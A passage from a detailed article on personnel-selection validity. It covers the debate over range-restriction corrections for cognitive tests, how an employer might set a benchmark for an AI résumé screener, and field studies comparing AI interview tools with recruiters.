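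The order of the figures fits Sackett's argument, but the evidence is weak. No employer in the first two groups hired on the test, yet their averages still differ by .04, so something else, perhaps the mix of jobs, can shift the average by as much as the later drop from .30 to .26. Even if hiring on the test explains that whole drop, it narrowed the spread of scores to only about .86 of the spread in studies where employers did not use the test. That is much less narrowing than the .62 in the European meta-analysis.

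Both sides now agree that employers seldom hire on one test alone, so range restriction is usually indirect even in predictive studies. Restriction can still be large in those studies, because a test in a hiring battery correlates strongly with the battery's total. If the tests correlate with one another at .25, each correlates with their sum at .66 in a battery of four and at .79 in a battery of two.

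### How much did employers already select on ability?

The size of the missing correction depends mainly on how strongly employers' earlier choices correlated with the tested ability. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that a value as high as .90 for this correlation is not implausible, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also think the 2006 correction method, which Sackett and colleagues used to gauge the possible error, understates range restriction.

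In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) gives reasons to expect a high correlation. Employers may well have used ability tests already, since a 2010 article co-written by Sackett himself described cognitive ability as "the workhorse of employee selection". Even without a formal test, employers look for people who can reason and learn, and they use qualifications and interviews, which both partly reflect ability. Workers tend to move towards jobs that suit their ability, which makes the people in any one job more alike. Selection continues after hiring, as employers dismiss weak performers and promote strong ones out of the job.

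If earlier hiring correlated at .70 with a cognitive test and employers took the top 30%, the simplest correction would raise the estimate from .31 to .38. A correlation of .90 would raise it to about .45.

Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such settings exist but are uncommon. The group favours correcting whenever a study records the necessary information.

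One weakness in Sackett's case is that the ceiling of .50 comes mostly from the correlations of single methods with ability, but employers usually combine several methods. If an interview correlates at .38 with ability and a biographical questionnaire at .50, the two combined would correlate with ability at .62 if they were unrelated to each other, or at about .55 if they correlated with each other at .30. Hiring the top 30% on the pair would then give a u-ratio of .85 to .88. This restriction is stronger than Sackett and colleagues assume but much weaker than Hunter's .67.

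### The dispute over the aptitude battery

The GATB, the government test behind the .51, is the best place to check these arguments because so many studies used it. Employers in those studies did not see the scores, so Sackett and colleagues say a ratio of .67 is possible only if employers had already chosen people on something that correlated at .80 or more with the test. They find it implausible that nearly all the employers used a similar test and also turned most applicants away.

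Two later calculations gave higher ratios. Sackett and colleagues raise Salgado and Moscoso's .77 to .86 by assuming that applicants are 10% less varied than the whole workforce. They also repeated Hunter's method, with the same assumption, on the raw data from a newer set of GATB studies and got a ratio of .94. The newer set covers about 38,000 people, roughly as many as the older one.

The table applies each ratio to the older studies' average correlation of .25, again with a reliability of .60 for the ratings.

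| Source of the ratio | u-ratio | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter (1983) | .67 | .45 |
| Salgado and Moscoso (2019) | .77 | .40 |
| The same, with the 10% allowance | .86 | .37 |
| Newer GATB studies, with the 10% allowance | .94 | .34 |
| No restriction | 1.00 | .32 |

The old and new studies followed the same procedures, and nobody has explained why their ratios differ. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues corrected neither set for range restriction. If the right ratios are .86 for the older set and .94 for the newer one, making no correction was slightly too strict, and their overall estimate for cognitive tests would rise from .31 to about .34.

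Cucina and Hayes defend using the whole workforce as the applicant pool. They argue that test-takers resembled the workforce because employment offices used the GATB to advise unemployed people on which jobs to try. They also reviewed the jobs in the studies and found that most were entry-level and only 4% required a degree. They doubt that workers had sorted themselves into jobs by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly. This contradicts Kulikowski, who relies on that kind of sorting. It also weakens the defence of .67, because if neither job requirements nor self-sorting narrowed the scores, it is unclear what did.

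Sackett's critics have a better argument from training. Hunter's correction also produced the accepted figure of .56 for how well cognitive tests predict performance in training. A separate study of 26,097 trainees at ten US Navy schools, using a different correction, found .546. Sackett and colleagues reply that the military had chosen its trainees partly on a cognitive test, so a large correction makes sense there. In the newer GATB studies of training, they found a ratio of 1.01, which means no restriction. The match with the Navy figure could therefore be a coincidence, although Sackett's group has not yet re-estimated the validity of cognitive tests for training.

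### Supervisors' ratings or the work itself

Cucina and Hayes also object to measuring performance by supervisors' ratings, which may miss how much an employee knows. Cognitive tests predict performance much better when researchers measure it by watching people do the job or testing them on it.

| Data | Corrections | Validity for ratings | Validity for hands-on or technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
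| Studies outside the GATB, collected by Hunter | Unreliable measures only | .27 | .49 |
| US Army's Project A, 1980s | Range restriction only | .15 | .63 to .65 |

Hunter's data make the fairer comparison because the hands-on scores come from people carrying out tasks. The Army's technical measures mix hands-on tests with ratings and written tests of job knowledge, and the written tests probably raise the correlation because they have a lot in common with cognitive tests. A meta-analysis across four branches of the US military used hands-on tests alone and found a validity of .44 for the general entrance test.

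Sackett and colleagues distinguish between maximum and typical performance. A soldier who repairs a radio while an examiner watches is probably trying hard, whereas a supervisor's rating reflects months of ordinary effort. Cucina and Hayes are not convinced that people in these studies tried their hardest, since researchers often tell participants that the results are only for research. They note that in the Army data, personality scores correlated about .25 with the technical measures but only .18 with ratings. If effort made no difference to the technical measures, personality scores should have predicted them poorly.

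The two groups disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. Sackett and colleagues agree that their .31 applies only to ratings of overall performance and that ability may well matter more for technical work. An employer who cares mainly about technical skill could reasonably expect a cognitive test to have a validity nearer .5 than .3. But almost everything researchers know about other selection methods comes from performance ratings, so it would be unfair to compare those methods with cognitive tests judged by a different criterion.

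### Other objections

Kulikowski objects to comparing .51, which applies to jobs of medium complexity, with .31, which covers all jobs. Cognitive tests predict better in more complex jobs, so pooling jobs of different complexity hides useful differences. Sackett and colleagues pooled them because the estimates for other methods also cover all kinds of jobs. In the older GATB studies, pooling lowers the estimate only from .36 to .32.

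Kulikowski also points out that the evidence for cognitive tests is much larger, with 884 samples and 88,894 people, compared with 105 samples and 7,864 people for structured interviews. A manager can buy a cognitive test ready-made, but "structured interview" covers many procedures, and the manager would have to write a good one for each job. This does not justify returning to .51, but it is a good reason not to treat .42 as the validity of whatever questions an employer writes.

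Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower figures but considers it dubious to use any corrected validities for selection. He argues that employers always work with restricted groups, so a correction describes a situation that does not exist. Sackett and colleagues reply that an employer choosing a method needs to know how well it will predict among applicants, and the correlation among those already hired understates that. Uncorrected figures would mislead an employer most about the methods it had relied on most heavily in hiring.

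### Lower figures since 2000

The data behind the .51 are more than 50 years old. Sackett and colleagues therefore pooled studies from this century in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024). Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, they found an average observed correlation of .16 between cognitive tests and overall job performance. The average rose to .22 after they corrected for unreliable ratings and, in the predictive studies, for range restriction.

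This result is hard for defenders of .51 to explain because the correlations fell even before any correction, from an average of .25 in the older GATB studies to .21 in the newer ones. If ratings have a reliability of .60, getting from .16 to .51 would require a u-ratio of about .36, which means employers would have to be more selective than if they all hired only the top 10% of applicants on the test itself. Even a validity of .31 would require a ratio of about .65.

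Ones and Viswesvaran had suspected bias when an early version of this work appeared as a conference poster. Researchers already regarded cognitive tests as established by 2000, so newer studies might come mainly from people trying to show that some other method improves prediction beyond those tests. In a check they called preliminary, Sackett and colleagues compared studies that had found such an improvement, studies that had looked for one without success, and studies that had not looked. The validities did not differ, and unpublished studies from consultants gave similar results to published ones.

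Researchers disagree about why the correlation has fallen. Sackett and colleagues suggest that work itself has changed. Manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, and supervisors there mostly rated the quantity and quality of output. Supervisors now also consider teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on cognitive ability. Cucina and Hayes call the decline a paradox, because jobs have become more complex and cognitive tests usually predict performance better in complex jobs. Both accounts could be true if ability now matters more for the technical part of a job but that part counts for less of the rating.

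Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute the decline to education. They studied applicants' scores on the Wonderlic, a short test of mental ability, in four periods, and found that scores had become more alike among people applying for the same occupation. More people now have degrees, and many employers use a degree as a stand-in for ability, so they filter applicants before anyone takes a test. Analysts who use the national spread of scores therefore overcorrect for range restriction.

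Steel and Fariborzi then analysed 649 validity coefficients from the GATB and the Wonderlic, also from four periods. Corrected and uncorrected correlations both fell steeply. At the extremes, the tests accounted for 42.3% of the variation in performance in the old data and 2.6% in recent data. They describe this as a 16-fold difference, but the correlations are .65 and .16, so the gain to an employer would differ about fourfold. They also found that range corrections now make very little difference in about 75% of cases.

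If Steel and Fariborzi are right, the critics are correct that employers filter heavily on ability, but much of that filtering now happens before people apply. The low validity estimates would then be accurate for applicants to jobs as employers now advertise them. If an employer dropped its degree requirement, its applicants would be more varied, and a cognitive test would probably predict better among them. Steel and Fariborzi consider degrees a very inefficient way to measure ability, so they see the decline as a reason for employers to reconsider degree requirements.

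In September 2025 six of the critics, including Kulikowski, Cucina, Oh and Ones, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which argues for continuing to use the tests in hiring and admissions.

### What would decide the dispute

The dispute is about missing data, mainly how widely applicants' scores varied and how employers had chosen the people whom researchers later tested. Both sides accept the arithmetic of range restriction and agree that an analyst with good data on applicants should correct for it. There is also little serious doubt about the observed correlations for cognitive tests, apart from suspected bias in the newest set.

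Researchers could collect those data cheaply. Sackett and colleagues suggest that anyone running a concurrent study should also give the test to the employer's current applicants, without using their scores to hire. Comparing the spread of scores in the two groups gives the u-ratio directly. A few dozen such studies, across different employers and types of job, would show whether the usual ratio for cognitive tests is nearer .90 or .70. Meta-analysts would also have to report which studies were concurrent and whether employers had used the test to hire, which many have not.

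Most of the hands-on evidence comes from the military in the 1980s or earlier. To settle the question of ratings, researchers would have to collect both hands-on scores and supervisors' ratings for the same people in today's civilian jobs. If cognitive tests still correlated at close to .5 with the hands-on scores but at about .2 with the ratings, the fall since the GATB studies would reflect what supervisors now reward.

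Researchers could check Steel and Fariborzi's explanation by comparing employers that require a degree with employers that have dropped the requirement for the same job. If the explanation is right, applicants' scores should vary more at the employers without the requirement, and the hiring test should predict better there. If validity is equally low at both, changes in the work or in the ratings are the likelier cause.

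## Which estimate should a gate use as its bar?

The dispute over corrections may last for years, but an employer considering a vendor's offer has to choose a figure now, and that choice can decide whether the vendor's system passes. The table compares the invented screener, which has an operational validity of .30, with published averages that the employer might use as its bar. The last column shows how the average performance of the 100 hires would change if the employer used the screener instead.

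| Bar | Validity | Screener's result | Change in performance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0 | Passes | +.42 |
| Unstructured interview, 2022 estimate | .19 | Passes | +.15 |
| Cognitive test, studies since 2000 | .22 | Passes | +.11 |
| Cognitive test, 2022 estimate | .31 | Roughly ties | −.01 |
| Unstructured interview, 1998 estimate | .38 | Fails | −.11 |
| Structured interview, 2022 estimate | .42 | Fails | −.17 |
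| Cognitive test, 1998 estimate | .51 | Fails | −.29 |

Measured against cognitive tests, the screener would have failed in 2021, tied in 2022 and passed in 2024, although nothing about it had changed.

The invented employer can avoid this problem because it has few enough applicants to give them all structured interviews. SIOP reports that Sackett's team suggested researchers judge other methods against structured interviews, as they once did with cognitive tests. The corrected estimates for structured interviews range from .37 to .70, and the screener fails against all of them. An employer with 50,000 applicants would still face the problem, because a cognitive test may be the best method it could use at that scale.

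### Correcting both sides alike

Before comparing two validities, an assessor needs to know which corrections each includes. Suppose a vendor's study finds an observed correlation of .20. Correcting for ratings with a reliability of .60 raises it to .26, and then correcting for range restriction, with the European studies' average u-ratio of .62, raises it to .40. The vendor could advertise the .40 and claim to beat the 2022 estimate of .31 for cognitive tests, but the .31 includes almost no correction for range restriction. The fair comparison is between .26 and .31, which puts the tool below cognitive tests.

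The same check narrows the gap between the screener and the 1998 figure of .51. If the screener's .30 includes only the correction for ratings, then applying Hunter's u-ratio of .67, which was used to get the .51, would raise it to .42. Removing the range correction from both figures instead leaves .30 against .36. The screener still fails, but by .06 to .09 instead of .21.

*The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to the 2022 ranking. Some of the ranking's estimates include a range correction and others do not, so a gap between two methods may be real or may come from the corrections. Integrity tests and cognitive tests tie at .31, for example, but only the integrity figure includes a substantial range correction. Without it, the two meta-analyses of integrity tests give .35 and .15, which average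 .25. Bobko and colleagues want analysts to handle range restriction the same way for every method.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that their principle of conservative estimation covers only one narrow choice, and that most of the objections concern other choices. They also have a good reason to treat integrity and cognitive tests differently. The integrity studies followed job applicants, and researchers had data on how much selection had narrowed their scores, whereas most of the cognitive studies tested current employees. Treating methods alike should therefore mean estimating for each one how much more applicants' scores varied than those of the people studied, even if the resulting corrections differ.

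An employer that studies its own workforce faces this problem because its current method has already selected the people in the study. If managers hired the top 20% of applicants based on unstructured interviews with a validity of .19, the interview ratings of those hired would correlate with performance at only about .09. A screener whose scores were unrelated to the interviews would keep its validity of .30, so its true lead of .11 would appear to be .21.

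The bias can also hurt a new tool. Sackett and colleagues describe an employer that switches test vendors and whose new vendor wants to validate its test on current staff. Because those employees were hired partly on a similar test, their scores on the new one are bunched together, which makes its validity look too low.

The criterion has to match too. In a study of supermarket cashiers that Sackett and colleagues cite, the number of items processed per minute had a reliability of .80 over one week and .95 over four. A tool with a true validity of .30 would have an observed validity of about .27 against one week's figures and .29 against four weeks'.

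### Cautious estimates and easy bars

Sackett and colleagues left out a doubtful range correction, which is sensible when describing a test to a client. But if the test is the bar, understating its validity makes the gate easier to pass. A screener with a validity of .33 would pass against their estimate of .31 for cognitive tests and fail against .35, the highest figure they consider plausible.

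Choosing the cautious estimate of rating reliability also lowers the bar. Sackett and colleagues point out that the higher of two reliability estimates is the cautious one because it produces the smaller correction.

It is better to use the best estimate for both the AI and its rival, and to add an explicit margin for the consequences of a wrong decision. If an assessor tries to be strict by using the lowest plausible figure for the AI and the highest for its rival, a tool could fail against an exact copy of itself. The vendor's tool in the earlier example, which has an observed validity of .20, would be rated .26 as the AI and .40 as the rival.

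The assessor can then repeat the comparison with other plausible corrections, as Bobko and colleagues recommend. If the verdict stays the same, the employer can ignore the dispute. If it changes, as it does for the screener against cognitive tests, the evidence does not show which method predicts better, and the employer should decide on other grounds, such as cost.

### The bar as a range

A method's validity varies widely around its average from one workplace to another. For six methods, the table shows the range of validities across the middle 80% of workplaces, using the 2022 estimates and assuming that validities follow a bell curve. The last column shows the share of workplaces where a screener with a constant validity of .30 would predict better than the method.

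| Method | Lower end | Average | Upper end | Workplaces where .30 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .18 | .42 | .66 | 26% |
| Job knowledge test | .23 | .40 | .57 | 22% |
| Biographical questionnaire with fitted weights | .26 | .38 | .50 | 19% |
| Work sample test | .21 | .33 | .45 | 37% |
| Cognitive test | .13 | .31 | .49 | 47% |
| Unstructured interview | −.01 | .19 | .40 | 75% |

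Structured interviews have the highest average, but the questionnaire is the method least likely to do worse than the screener. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse employer might prefer the questionnaire for this reason. But someone has to develop it and fit the weights on a large sample.

The lower end of a range would make a poor bar, because a gate that required a validity of only .18, the lower end for structured interviews, would pass the average unstructured interview. The gain from a method is proportional to its validity, so the average validity determines the average gain. An employer that mainly wants more output should therefore use the average, or the best estimate for its own situation. An employer that fears a bad result more than it values a good one can use the lower end as its bar if it also uses the lower end of the screener's range. If the screener's validity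 had a standard deviation of .05 across workplaces, its lower end would be .24.

Sackett and colleagues attribute some of the variation to how well a selection method is designed and carried out, which the employer controls. For example, assessment centre ratings predict performance better when the assessors include both psychologists and managers than when they all come from one group. An employer that bases its interview questions on a careful study of the job and trains its interviewers can reasonably set its bar near or above .42. An employer that would reuse generic questions should expect a lower figure.

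### Accuracy on new cases

Published averages come mostly from other workplaces, so they are a reasonable guide to how well a method would work in a new one. A vendor's figure may come from the same records it used to build its model. A fitted model picks up chance patterns in those records as well as real ones, and the chance patterns don't recur in new records.

Suppose a formula is a weighted sum of facts, none of which is related to performance. Its expected squared correlation with performance in the records used for fitting is the number of facts divided by one less than the number of people. With 20 useless facts and 200 hires, that is 20 ÷ 199, or about .10, which corresponds to a correlation of about .32. A worthless formula would therefore look as good as the invented screener on those records, but it would not predict the performance of the next 200 hires.

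More data shrinks the problem. With 2,000 hires, 20 useless facts produce a correlation of only about .10. If a formula with 20 facts shows a validity of .30 on those hires, its estimated validity for new applicants is about .27 after the usual adjustment. Models more flexible than a weighted sum can fit chance patterns more closely, so their validity may drop more.

A gate should accept only figures measured on people whose records played no part in building the model or choosing between versions of it. Records from a different employer make a harder test than a random sample held back from the original employer, because hiring patterns and rating habits differ between employers. The same rule applies to a bar fitted to data. In the hiring studies that compared formulas with experts, the formula's validity was .44 with ideal weights but .40 for new people, so an AI system should have to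 beat .40.

### What the screener adds

An employer that already runs structured interviews might use the screener alongside them. In that case the useful figure is the validity of the two together. If a and b are the validities of two methods and c is the correlation between their scores, the best weighting of the two gives:

combined validity = √((a² + b² − 2abc) ÷ (1 − c²))

The table applies this to the screener and an average structured interview, for an employer hiring the top 20%.

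| Correlation between the two scores | Combined validity | Gain over the interview alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .52 | .13 |
| .30 | .46 | .05 |
| .50 | .43 | .02 |
| .70 | .42 | 0 |

How much a tool adds to the interview depends heavily on how much the two overlap. A tool with a validity of only .15 whose scores were unrelated to the interview ratings would add more than a stronger screener whose scores correlated with those ratings at .50. A gate that rejected every tool weaker than the current method would reject useful additions like this one.

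How much a résumé screener overlaps with a client's existing methods probably depends on what it measures. Bobko and colleagues object that the 2022 ranking mixes attributes of people, such as cognitive ability, with ways of collecting information, such as interviews, which can reflect many attributes at once. A résumé screener is also a way of collecting information. If its scores mostly reflect education and reasoning, it will overlap with a cognitive test, so a vendor should report how the screener's scores correlate with those from the methods a client already uses.

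If the screener would replace a whole set of methods, the fair bar is the best set the employer could run. For combinations of one to five common methods, the revised average is .47. The screener alone falls .17 short, which lowers performance by .24 of a standard deviation. An advantage of this bar is that the dispute hardly changes it, since it was .51 under the old estimates.

The researchers Barrett and Doverspike doubt that any employer would use all six methods in Sackett's largest combination. Sackett and colleagues answer that they also examined every smaller combination. Two methods are enough to set a high bar. An employer with 500 applicants could use both a structured interview and a biographical questionnaire, which would together have a validity of about .48 if their scores correlated at .37, the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues cite from a review of five common methods.

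### Group differences

Methods with similar validity can have very different effects on who gets hired. In the United States, assessors often describe the effect with an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's hiring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A common benchmark is .80.

The table shows what the average score gaps between Black and White applicants imply for an employer whose cut-off lets it hire 20% of White applicants. It assumes scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The last row adds the two scores with equal weight and assumes they correlate at .30.

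| Method | Validity | Gap, in standard deviations | Hired per 100 Black applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Structured interview | .42 | .23 | 14 | .71 |
| Biographical questionnaire | .38 | .33 | 12 | .60 |
| Cognitive test | .31 | .79 | 5 | .26 |
| Structured interview plus cognitive test | .45 | .63 | 7 | .35 |

Adding the cognitive test to the interview raises validity by .03 and halves the number of Black applicants hired. Under the 1998 figures, the test would have raised validity much more. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), which covers six methods, likewise finds that leaving out cognitive tests generally lowers validity little or not at all and substantially reduces adverse impact. Employers would still have to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of .80, though less than researchers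 had thought.

Score gaps vary by country and by group, so an employer should look for local figures. *General mental ability testing and adverse impact in the United Kingdom* (2024) pools cognitive scores from more than two million people and finds an average gap of .65 between Black and White test-takers and .33 between Asian and White test-takers. Zhang et al. (2023) conclude that machine learning is unlikely to resolve adverse impact but may help find incremental improvements.

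A gate should therefore record the group gap beside the validity, for both the screener and its alternatives. If the screener had a gap of .10, its ratio of hiring rates would be .87, and it would be a better choice than a cognitive test with a validity of .31, because a difference of .01 in validity makes almost no difference to the employer. The comparison with a structured interview is harder, because the interview improves performance by .17 of a standard deviation more than the screener but has a lower ratio, .71. How much performance to give up for more equal hiring rates is a value judgement. The employer should make it before seeing the vendor's results, when it has less reason to bend the rule.

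### When to replace the published averages

Sackett and colleagues describe their averages as a road map for finding methods that are likely to be useful, and warn against expecting the same validity in any particular setting. They recommend looking first at the results for similar jobs within each meta-analysis, then at individual studies in similar workplaces. They also see value in a local study, where the employer measures how well a method predicts its own people's performance.

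An employer can combine a local study with a published average, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the invented employer tries structured interviews on 100 of its current staff and finds a validity of .25 after correcting for unreliable ratings. Chance error in that result has a standard deviation of about .13. The validity of structured interviews varies between workplaces by .19, so the published average of .42 is a less certain estimate for this employer. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty puts 69% of the weight on the local result and gives a combined estimate of .30. The bar drops from .42 to .30, and the screener now ties with structured interviews as this employer conducts them.

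The published figure should get more weight where results vary less. Validities for biographical questionnaires vary by only .09, so a local study of the same size would get about a third of the weight. A local study is therefore most valuable for methods such as interviews, whose quality depends on the people who run them. It is also valuable when the job is unusual, or when the employer cares about an outcome other than supervisors' ratings, which most published studies use.

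Local figures also need careful correction. Sackett and colleagues recommend having two qualified supervisors rate each employee, so the employer can estimate how reliable its ratings are. If that is impossible, they recommend using reliability estimates from similar workplaces or published averages. An employer without credible data on the spread of applicants' scores should leave out the range correction for both the screener and its rival, and say that both figures are probably too low.

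Many employers hire too few people to learn much from their own records. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, recommend synthetic validation, which uses published evidence to estimate validity for a particular situation. For example, a small firm hiring a bookkeeper could use studies of jobs with similar demands, which would give it a more relevant bar than an average across all jobs.

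## How do AI hiring tools do against each baseline?

Researchers have mostly compared AI hiring tools with the people who rate applicants now. The tools often do well in these comparisons, but few studies test them against a structured interview or an established test and then measure how people perform on the job. A tool can also do well against one baseline and badly against another. In one field experiment, an AI scorer agreed with recruiters much less than they agreed with one another, yet its scores better predicted who would find work.

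### Agreement with human raters

Many studies compare the scores a tool gives applicants with those a trained person would give. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016. In the earliest, by Campion and colleagues, software scored written job applications, and its scores correlated with those of highly trained raters at roughly .60, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another. Later studies, including those by Koenig and colleagues (2023) and Liff and colleagues (2024), extended the method to assessment exercises and video interviews.

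*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger example by Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker. Their software learned from 33 million words that 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs had written in response to simulated business problems. Its scores for 1,168 new applicants correlated at .63 with those of three assessors, each with more than 30 years' experience. Bronkhorst works for an assessment firm, Evalex Talent Solutions.

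Agreement of this kind does not show that a tool is accurate. Suppose a tool knows nothing about applicants except the judgement that the raters share. Then:

tool's validity = one rater's validity × (agreement between tool and rater ÷ agreement between two raters)

If each rater has a validity of .30, and the raters agree at .60 with one another and with the tool, the tool's validity is also .30. A tool that captured the raters' shared judgement perfectly would agree with each rater at .77 and have a validity of .39, but the employer could get the same result by averaging many raters. Software that imitates raters can remove their random errors but not the mistakes they have in common, so a perfect imitation is only as valid as their shared judgement.

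Passing a similar number of applications is even weaker evidence that a tool matches its baseline. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares two ways of screening invented résumés with language models. In one, a model judges each résumé in a single step, and in the other, an agent acting for the applicant exchanges messages with an agent acting for the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications but chose different ones, and some choices changed when the researchers reran the procedures.

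### AI scores and recruiters' scores

A tool may also detect things that raters miss, in which case agreement with them understates its value. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) could check this in *A Brave New World of Hiring* because they followed applicants for a year. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to five fixed questions on a platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used.

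The platform's AI scored 1,019 of these interviews from the transcripts alone, and four professional recruiters scored them from the recordings on the same scale. About a year later, the researchers found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. They also had a score for each résumé from a widely used commercial screening tool. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome rose with a one standard deviation increase in score. The figures for the résumé screener also cover applicants who did not record an interview.

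| Outcome about a year later | AI interview score | Recruiters' interview score | Résumé screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | +4.3 |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive as either the recruiters' scores or the résumé screener's. The AI did better on every outcome, but the evidence that it beat the recruiters is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When the researchers put the AI's and the recruiters' scores in one model, the difference was significant only at the 10% level on the two preregistered outcomes. The clearest difference was on seniority, an outcome they added later. The résumé screener, which needed no interview, predicted whether candidates got a new job about as well as the recruiters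 did, and clearly less well than the AI interview score.

The AI score correlated about .14 with finding a new job, and the recruiters' score about .08. Agreement between the AI and the recruiters was only .43, compared with .66 among the recruiters, so a gate based on agreement would have rejected the AI tool even though it predicted better. If the AI score had contained only information the recruiters also had, the formula above would put its correlation with finding a new job at about .05.

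The recruiters may have predicted less well than the AI for several reasons. Their scores for later answers correlated at more than .80 with their score for the first, compared with .49 to .56 for the AI, which suggests that they formed an early impression and kept it. Their scores also drifted over the working day and became less predictive. Random error alone doesn't explain the gap, because even averaging the scores of unlimited similar recruiters would have given a correlation of no more than .10. The AI had also learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, who may have been better judges than the four recruiters.

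The study measured whether applicants found a new job, not how well they performed in it. Someone who stayed happily in a good position counted as not having found one. A person who speaks well in interviews may get more offers without doing better work, and some applicants may have found jobs at employers that used the same scoring tool. The study therefore shows that the AI was better than four recruiters at identifying people whom employers would hire, but not which of those people would have done the advertised jobs well.

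### An AI interviewer with people deciding

In the largest experiment, AI conducted interviews and human recruiters decided whether to make offers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of them to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human interviewer, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose. Before deciding, recruiters reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test of language and analytical skills.

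| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to eight more people in the job after a month. The results include everyone assigned to each group, so they account for the 5% of interviews that applicants ended because they did not want to talk to an AI and the 7% in which the AI had technical trouble. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would lead to more offers.

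More people were retained because more people started. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later. The higher offer rate doesn't show better selection either, because recruiters could have become more lenient. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those applicants higher marks, mainly by moving people from low scores to medium ones. If leniency were the whole explanation, the extra hires should have been weaker, but in a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian adds in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention gain lasts up to four months.

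People hired through AI interviews performed as well on the job as those hired through human ones, and the AI interviews filled more posts from the same applicants. That matters a great deal to a firm that constantly needs staff, but less to an employer with 100 posts and 500 applicants. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as the human-led ones.

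The human interviewers were a better baseline than the invented employer's managers because they had a structured guide with up to 14 topics. But the typical human interview covered only five topics, while the typical AI interview covered nine. The AI may have done better because it followed the guide more closely. Training the recruiters to do the same might have produced a similar gain, but the experiment had no group that tested this.

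AI interviews also led applicants to speak in ways that recruiters reward, such as having more exchanges with the interviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that a fluent conversation can reward a communication style unrelated to the job. This is less of a concern in customer service, where the job is talking to people. Jabarian considers current voice AI best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the experiment.

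### An AI interview added to the résumé

Some employers would use an AI interview to help recruiters choose whom to interview in person. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested this on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four authors work. Their baseline was a recruiter who saw each applicant's résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job.

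In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers showed the AI's report to some recruiters and withheld it from others. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted. The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The 95% range for the gap is about 1 to 34 percentage points. In a second experiment, on a live search for a junior engineer with 34,493 applicants, the gap was 20 points, but its range includes zero.

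The report was useful partly because the AI interviews checked what applicants said about themselves. About 21% of those interviewed in the second experiment listed at least one required skill on their résumé that they could not demonstrate to the AI. An independent expert who watched 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had any proficiency in a skill.

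The results support using the report to predict what a hiring manager will think, which saves managers' time. They are weaker evidence of who will do the job well, because the manager's interview is itself an imperfect predictor. Five months later, 23% of applicants who had passed the AI interview and 21% of those who had failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn. LinkedIn is a crude measure and applicants find jobs for many reasons, but a strong test of ability should probably have produced a larger gap. Aka and colleagues have no data on performance after hiring, and they expect the benefit to be smaller for experienced candidates, whose résumés contain more information.

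### Applicants who drop out

Employers can only choose among the applicants who complete the selection process, and some AI tools cause many applicants to drop out. Avery and colleagues asked a control group of applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, and 85% did. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, compared with 40% of those invited to record their answers. Recorded interviews therefore reduced continuation by 53% relative to the control group, and live interviews reduced it by 20%, though the live interview figure comes from only 94 people.

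Most of the drop in completion came from asking applicants to record their answers. Telling them that AI would score the answers reduced completion by a further 3 points compared with human scoring, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate survey experiment, 606 people in similar occupations imagined being invited to either a recorded or a live interview. Those in the recorded group thought the process was less fair and expected more competitors.

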